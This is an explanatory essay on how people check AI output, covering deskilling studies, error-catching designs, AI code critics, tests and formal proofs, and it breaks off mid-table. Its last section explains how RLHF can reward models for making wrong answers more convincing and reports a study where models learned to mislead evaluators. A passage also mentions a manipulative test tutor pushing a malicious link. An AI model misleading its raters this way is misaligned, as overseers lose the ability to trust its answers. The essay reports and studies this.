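### The verification burden

In an article republished by the Kansas Press Association, Karen Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend checking AI output. Feigh compares AI to a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for either.

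Checking is burdensome partly because it's hard to know when to stop. Writers can usually tell when a report is finished, but checkers don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Feigh gives the example of airport screeners, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones. So as an AI improves and its errors become rarer, checkers may be more likely to miss each one.

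People may also lack the motivation to check. Writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. If checking does turn up an error, someone has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. The model by Huang and colleagues doesn't allow for people finding an error and leaving it uncorrected.

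Checking and redoing AI drafts can take as much time as the AI saves. As a rough example, suppose a human assistant needs 60 minutes to write an itinerary. With AI, it takes 2 minutes to get a draft and 25 to check it, but one draft in four is so bad that the assistant has to write the itinerary from scratch. That adds an average of 15 minutes, for a total of 42, which saves 18. If half the drafts are that bad, the average is 57 minutes, which saves only 3. If checking also takes 30 minutes instead of 25, the average is 62 minutes, which is slower than working without AI.

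As Feigh says, the studies don't establish a universal verification "tax". In one trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and it compared working with and without AI, so it doesn't isolate the time spent on checking. The slowdown may also reflect the kind of software these developers worked on. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who started using AI produced 44% more changes in newer codebases but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

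In most of the field evidence, checking reduces the gains without cancelling them. The 30% rise in releases already reflects any time developers spent checking and fixing. At the software company, each developer's output roughly doubled, even though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get through review. But neither figure accounts for errors that people discover later.

The person who saves the time may also not be the one who does the checking. At the software company, the load on each reviewer doubled. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that overloaded expert reviewers may resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI output more and approve it faster. The queue would then get shorter, and a manager watching only the queue might think the problem was solved.

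## Whether relying on AI weakens the ability to check

A programmer who writes a function alone usually gets it wrong a few times first. They run it, read the error message, look for the cause and try again, and so learn what faulty code looks like. If an AI writes the function correctly at the first attempt, they finish sooner but miss that practice. The idea that accuracy falls over months of AI use is based on this loss of practice. People who hand over the work would no longer learn to recognise errors, so they would become worse at checking what the AI gives them.

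Several junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they no longer make the mental effort that finding an answer used to take, and that this effort was part of how they learned. In 12 of the 13 accounts, AI had replaced the questions they would have asked about how to implement something or which library to choose. People aren't always good judges of how much they have learned, so the interviews make it plausible that skipping this effort reduces learning, but they don't show by how much.

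### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and doubting it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* separates two ways that AI could leave people less able. An expert may stop practising and get worse (deskilling), or a novice may never get good (never-skilling). People can also lose confidence in a skill that hasn't changed.

Slower learning, lost skill and lost confidence each need a different test. Suppose two trainee auditors can both find 40 of 100 mistakes planted in a set of accounts. Six months later, the one who worked alone finds 70 and the one who used AI finds 55. The AI user has improved, so AI would look harmless without the other trainee's score for comparison. An experienced auditor who drops from 90 to 80 has lost skill, but showing that AI was the cause would require a comparison group. If the auditor still finds 90 but now expects to find only 70, only their confidence has changed.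 When the three-wave study asked people whether they could check solutions, it measured only their confidence.

Most experiments on this question test whether people can solve problems alone after using AI, which is only indirect evidence about whether they can check its answers. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who knew the answer to a problem were usually better at judging the AI's answer. But someone can forget how to construct a proof and still be able to follow one.

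### Logic puzzles after AI help

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 US graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using a list of clues. Everyone worked alone for at least eight minutes, then did a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI, and the others could ask it for help once per puzzle, for a small deduction from their score. The AI revealed the correct position of one object to 47 people and of three objects to 43.

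Most people improved, with the median rate rising from 1.89 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.35 in the last, so for most people the question is whether AI slowed their learning. On average, people who had been able to reveal three objects did about as well in the last phase as those who had never had AI. People who had been able to reveal only one did somewhat worse, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their help was sometimes useless because it could duplicate information they already had from a clue.

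The averages hide a split by initial ability. The table shows how many objects people placed correctly per minute in the last phase.

| First-phase performance | No AI | AI that revealed three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 4.82 | 5.19 |
| Below the median | 3.36 | 2.63 |

The weaker solvers asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and spent less of their time working alone. They were also slightly more likely to believe they had found a strategy.

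Wu and colleagues also matched people who used AI with people who had performed similarly in the first phase but never used it. The 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for their matches. The 36 light users did at least as well as their matches, placing 4.95 objects correctly against 4.61.

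People chose how much help to ask for, so this is weaker evidence against heavy use than it looks. Being tired or bored might have led someone both to ask more often and to do worse later. The matching is also rough. Neither set of matches had used AI, yet their scores differ by 0.38 objects, nearly half the gap between the heavy users and their matches.

A follow-up experiment addressed part of this problem by randomly varying the price of help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people the same kind of puzzle with no AI, cheap AI help or expensive AI help. When they later worked alone, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group and 87 for the expensive-help group. Easy access to AI seems to have made people slower on their own, and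 a higher price was enough to prevent that.

In the follow-up, the time people spent working on each puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for that time and people's initial ability, the number of requests for help didn't predict improvement. If the relationship between time and improvement is causal, someone who struggles with a puzzle and then asks for help may learn about as much as someone who never asks.

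The puzzles hardly measure checking. After a first attempt, people learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones, so finding their own mistakes was part of the task. But neither paper reports separately how well people found those mistakes.

### Less skill, or less effort?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some people practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

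| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and AI could help weak solvers reach three. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before the practice, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

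Some of the remaining gap may be due to reduced effort. In each experiment, the extra skipping would account for about half of the lost answers if people could have solved every problem they skipped. People who have only lost patience could do better as soon as something depended on it. But they may also not check an AI's answer, whatever their skill.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The people who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. Using the AI can't explain their higher score, so they must have differed from the rest in some way that the earlier test didn't pick up, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

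In a 2025 experiment summarised by Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues varied the kind of AI help that high-school students received while practising maths. Students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version that guided them through the work partly prevented this harm.

### Programmers who meet fewer errors

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the mechanism. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

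The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01) and wasn't significantly faster. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the result isn't only about junior programmers. The AI group learned less of Trio rather than losing a skill, since no participant knew Trio beforehand.

The quiz had questions on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). Anthropic describes debugging as crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong, and the gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions. This is probably because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

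This is the best support for the mechanism, but it's fairly weak. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the breakdown by type of question, and each type had only a few questions. The gap was smallest for reading code, which people also need to do to check an AI's work. The quiz came right after about half an hour of work, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up within a week.

From screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

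| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
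| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about what the group without AI must have scored, given the overall gap. So they seem to have used AI without learning less. In two of those three patterns, people let the AI write code, which suggests that doing so does little harm if they then work to understand the code.

People who had the AI do the checking scored lowest. They also took the longest, so they may have asked for help because they were already struggling. The group had four people, and participants weren't randomly assigned to patterns of AI use, so the table doesn't show whether the struggling or the reliance on AI came first.

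AI can also give people practice at finding errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with an assistant that deliberately put bugs in its code. Many said the activity helped them understand code and learn to debug, and one valued seeing mistakes they might not have made alone. These are the students' own impressions, and confirming them would require a later test without AI.

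### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested people's ability to spot fake news over a month. In three rounds, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed some of them with a chatbot that looked up evidence and tried to talk them out of wrong judgments. Then they judged new items alone.

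The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items afterward was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they got worse at recognising fakes.

This drop may not be deskilling. People also judged items alone at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those items didn't change significantly over the month. A lost skill should have lowered accuracy there too. Perhaps people put less effort into the items that came right after they had help, or had grown tired of the study. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group that judged headlines for a month without it.

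The steady first score is still disappointing. People were no better at telling real items from fake ones after several conversations about why particular items were real or fake, so they may have failed to gain a skill. Rani and colleagues had also removed the items that their system got wrong in testing, so people had little reason to practise doubting the AI.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

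Evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes mainly from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

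Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

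Spotting an adenoma unaided takes much the same skill as noticing one the AI has missed, so this study comes closer to testing the ability to check than a logic puzzle does. But it didn't measure how often doctors caught the AI's misses or dismissed its false alarms.

The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have spent less time on each one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, and that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.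 Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

When the doctors in the study used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they found before they had it. That difference could be due to chance. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, a lower rate with it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

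*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, over 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

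The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterward than before, and the inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between the doctors, whose shares of the colonoscopies varied between periods. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, and the inexperienced doctors might have improved more without AI.

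The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might be temporary. Another possibility is that doctors who use AI become worse only at spotting small growths, since the Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian paper describes, found that doctors with high detection rates improved faster at unaided work after AI arrived, though they might have improved anyway.

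Some doctors dispute that a fall in unaided detection would be a loss. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to work the AI doesn't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure how well the doctors exposed the bowel. In their reply to the letter, they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

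## What helps people catch errors

Designers of AI tools have tried many ways of helping people notice mistakes, including explanations, enforced pauses and second opinions from another AI. These methods can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of an AI's answers, or cut overreliance just by making them reject more, so neither result alone shows that people have become better at spotting errors. A better test is whether a method widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

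Suppose an AI tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. One change to the tool makes its answers look more polished, and another gives users a checklist of its typical mistakes.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Score if the AI gets 75 right | Score if the AI gets 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80% | 60% | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Polished answers | 92% | 72% | 20 | 76 | 44 |
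| Checklist | 84% | 48% | 36 | 76 | 60 |

Both changes raise the score from 70 to 76, so they would look equally good in a study that measured only accuracy. But the polish makes people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, which helps only when the AI is usually right. On a set of trick questions where the AI gets only 25 right, the polish lowers the score, while the checklist still raises it.

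Paying people for right answers and telling them immediately how they did widened the gap in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. At work, though, there may be no one who knows the right answer soon enough to give that feedback.

### Showing more of the AI's reasoning

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 based on each car's photos and specifications. The model's verdicts were right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the specifications alone, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both. The table is calculated from the published results.

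| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in points | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The extra information had a similar effect to the polish. People who saw the fullest display were 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the overall verdict, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong.

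Across all the groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to cause an error as to fix one, partly because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong. People did reject wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice (39% against 28%), but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict, which would have given them a score of 75%.

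The separate verdicts changed people's behavior only when they agreed. Seeing them agree lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. All the verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Disagreement might be a useful warning in a real system, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it.

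### Offering two answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested showing people two possible answers from an AI model, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people who saw its two most likely answers got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people without the suggestions, who could still search the web. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7% in that study.

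About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had got right. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on questions the model had got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

The experiment had no group that saw only one answer, so it doesn't show whether adding a second helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second even when it was right, so the second often seems not to have helped. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

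### Choosing which questions go to people

An organisation could ask people to check only the questions that they are likely to get right and the AI is likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so sending people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to about 78%.

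The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is about four more right answers out of 952 and could easily be chance. The rules compared the model's confidence with the people's, but GPT-5-mini was often just as confident when it was wrong. On questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right. Routing therefore still depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, but the rule that picks the questions has to do it.

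The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence to whether the person or the model is right. In one set of factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one fact that was easy to look up. In conversations with a manipulative AI tutor, people were better at spotting attempts to extract personal information, and the model was better at spotting suspicious links. The researchers noticed these patterns after seeing the results, so a rule that used them to decide whose answer to trust would need a new test. The participants also weren't specialists, and specialists might correct the model on more of the technical questions.

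The researchers also had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and sent people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some questions that needed several separate facts, but it failed on every conversation that involved possible deception. In one, the tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behavior.

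### Answering first

Someone who sees an AI's answer straight away may never form their own view to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to prevent this, which it called cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it.

People looked at a photo of a meal and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table shows how well people identified it.

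| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They must therefore have become less accurate on questions where the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. On these rough figures, the gap between how often people accepted right suggestions and how often they accepted wrong ones grew from 8 percentage points to 19, so the forcing designs seem to have helped people tell them apart. The benefit to accuracy was small because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

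Later studies of similar designs are less encouraging. In the trial mentioned earlier from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors scored 82% if they answered before consulting a customised GPT-4 and 85% if they used it from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.03). The AI alone scored higher than either group, so answering first may have encouraged doctors to keep worse answers.

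Answering first also seems to have made GPT-4's second opinion less independent, because the doctors pasted their own answers into the chat. Although GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't been given a doctor's answer. A check is more likely to be independent if people leave their own answer out of the prompt.

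Forming a view first also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write an essay recommending a decision based on a set of conflicting documents. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot for the first third of the time scored an average of 3.8, and those who had it only for the last third scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the early group scored 4.5 and the late group 5.8, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. People who never had the chatbot also scored 5.8 with 30 minutes, so getting it late neither lowered nor raised the average score. The essays measure how well people reasoned from the documents, not whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

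Other designs interrupt people with questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. People prompted to look for the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people prompted to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. In one adjusted analysis, people given the assumptions prompt gave less accurate feedback than those given no prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence that such questions help.

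### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. This would account for the used-car result, since the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. It also fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people could follow a highlighted route and see whether it crossed a wall.

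The same principle could help the mortgage borrower from the first section. If the chatbot lists the interest rate, fees and number of years it used, the borrower can compare them with the loan offer and notice that the chatbot assumed thirty years instead of seven. A paragraph on why low fees suit short loans would sound just as helpful but wouldn't reveal the mistake. Even with the list, a borrower who doesn't know the right formula wouldn't notice if the chatbot used a wrong one.

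Checkable explanations can also save time. Many of the warnings from programs that scan code for bugs are false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations from a language model cut the average time reviewers needed to validate a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. Faster decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, because an explanation that persuaded reviewers to dismiss real bugs would also save time.

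Fok and Weld think the answers to most tasks can't easily be verified, whatever explanation the AI gives. A forecast or a judgment about a used car may have nothing as easy to check as the wall in the maze. Explanations can also stop helping on the hardest decisions, as the earlier experiment with highlighted words showed.

### AI critics and their false alarms

Another option is to have a second AI look for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they seem to have rejected some of its mistaken reports.

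A critic can catch nearly every error by objecting to nearly everything. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes a setting that controls how aggressively the critic searches. A more aggressive search misses fewer bugs but invents more. The share of bugs a critic catches is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless its rate of false alarms is also known.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 114 pairs of code modules for computer hardware, each pair containing one correct module and one faulty one. The reviewers saw one module at a time. In total, they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. The table shows results for four of the reviewers.

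| AI reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 67.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 39.4 |

GPT-4.1 caught more of the faulty modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 did, but it was a far worse reviewer because it also rejected most of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same tendency to reject correct code in ordinary software.

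False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. Half of Mahmud's modules were faulty, but suppose only 50 of a company's 1,000 modules are faulty. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would flag about 48 faulty modules and 275 correct ones, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag the same 48 and only 17 correct ones, so 74% of its warnings would be right. An engineer would have to check 65 modules instead of 1,000, and would have good reason to take each warning seriously.

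Some of the false alarms were easy to prevent. The reviewers normally gave a verdict before a reason, and they rarely changed the verdict afterward. When Mahmud told GPT-4.1 to work through the code and give its reason first, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Taking a majority vote of several answers from the same model didn't help, because the model usually made the same mistake each time.

Mahmud also found that bugs planted for a test are easier to catch than real ones. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real AI-written bug but only 9 of 504 for a planted one. Studies that use planted errors may therefore make critics look more reliable than they would be in real use.

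AI critics can also find errors that human experts overlook. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of research papers against a pool of known flaws. The best AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws this AI reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another AI reviewer. A reviewer can therefore find more flaws without inventing more, but authors still have to work out which criticisms are real.

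Agreement among critics can be misleading, as it was with the used cars. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents endorsed a claim about a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against such claims. The paper also describes how curl, an open-source project, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of genuine ones below 5%. The false reports had used up the time of the people who had to check them.

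OpenAI uses an AI critic on its own code because AI now writes more code than people can thoroughly check, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that the company chose to limit false alarms even if the critic finds fewer bugs, and that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That suggests the comments were often useful, although a programmer can also change code that was fine. In a talk about the system, Trębacz warned that developers may rely on it too much. If they take a lack of comments as proof that the code is correct, they are overrelying on the critic instead of on the AI that wrote the code.

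### Software tests

Running a program can settle questions that remain open after reading it. In *Refute-or-Promote*, better arguments between agents didn't resolve the most instructive failure, but a single test did. A test compares what the program does with what it should do, so a fluent explanation can't change the result.

But a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose the payroll manager's 200 past cases of holiday pay all involve full-time staff. A program could pass every one and still underpay every part-time worker. AI can write more tests, but *Aletheia* (2026) notes that automatically generated tests often miss cases, and that it's hard to specify the right result for open-ended tasks.

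Tests can also be wrong about the cases they do cover. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of modules and found that six of the supposedly faulty modules worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator that ran the tests. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had appeared to miss. In another case, all 12 reviewers failed on the same module because the reference code, which Mahmud had counted as correct, did not match the written specification. Someone had to read both to find the mismatch.

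### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes both the claim and the proof in a form that a computer can process. A small program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks. An AI can therefore make a thousand failed attempts before it finds a valid proof, without anyone having to read them.

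The production problem from the three-wave study makes a small example. This is a complete proof in Lean that no allowed plan earns more than 5,000:

```
theorem best_plan (A B : Nat)
    (capacity : A + B ≤ 100)
    (extra : B ≤ A + 20) :
    50 * A + 30 * B ≤ 5000 := by omega
```

The first line declares A and B as non-negative whole numbers. The next two lines give the factory's limits, and the last gives the claim about profit. The word "omega" calls a built-in procedure that finds a proof for simple arithmetic like this. Since 100 units of A earn exactly 5,000, that plan must be the best, and nobody has to check the 3,511 allowed plans one by one.

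Lean can't check whether those lines describe the real factory. An AI might misread the 20-unit rule as requiring at least 20 units of B, as some participants may have done, and replace the third line with "20 ≤ B". It could then prove that no plan earns more than 4,600, and Lean would accept the proof. The proof would be valid for the misread problem, but it would seem to confirm the common wrong answer of 80 A and 20 B.

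Other mismatches are harder to see because they depend on Lean's conventions. The whole numbers used here can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Someone who uses these numbers to define a company's profit as revenue minus costs can therefore prove that no company makes a loss. A reader who knows accounting but not Lean would probably miss the problem.

The person then has to read the claim and the definitions it uses, and decide whether they match the question. This saves a lot of work when the proof is long, because the claim may take a few lines and the proof thousands. The reader still has to understand both the subject and the formal language. A factory manager who can't read the third line is in much the same position as the mortgage borrower, but can ask an expert to check four lines instead of a whole argument.

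## Why it matters for evaluating and training AI

AI developers rely on people to write the answer keys for tests of AI ability, compare the answers of rival models, and give the ratings that supply rewards in training. A borrower who accepts a wrong mortgage total from a chatbot makes a bad decision for one household. But if a paid rater approves the same total, the developer may train the next version on that rating, making everyone who uses it slightly more likely to get a similar mistake.

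### How training on human ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. A model answers many prompts, and people rate the answers or pick the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

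None of these steps requires anyone to find out whether an answer is correct. The method rewards approval, which is

approval = c × r + (1 − c) × w

where c is the share of answers that are correct, r is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and w is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Approval rises if the model is right more often, but it also rises if the model's wrong answers become more convincing. With some made-up figures for easy and hard tasks:

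| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct (c) | 90% | 50% |
| Correct answers approved (r) | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved (w) | 5% | 60% |
| Approval | 86% | 70% |
| Approval if c rises by 10 points | 95% | 72% |
| Approval if w rises by 10 points | 87% | 75% |

On the easy tasks, getting more answers right raises approval by 9 points, while making errors more convincing raises it by only 1. On the hard tasks, the gains are 2 points for accuracy and 5 for persuasion. The reward for an extra correct answer is r − w, the difference between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, which also measures how well raters tell them apart. If raters can't tell them apart at all, the difference is zero and getting more answers right doesn't raise approval.

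This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. But the formula describes only the incentive, so training may still improve accuracy on hard tasks if the model can easily become more accurate and can't easily become more persuasive.

### An early direct test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators, using small open models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to judge the choice. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

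The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model built from the public's preferences between chatbot answers, and the other used a reward model built from judgments of arguments about these passages. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
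|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
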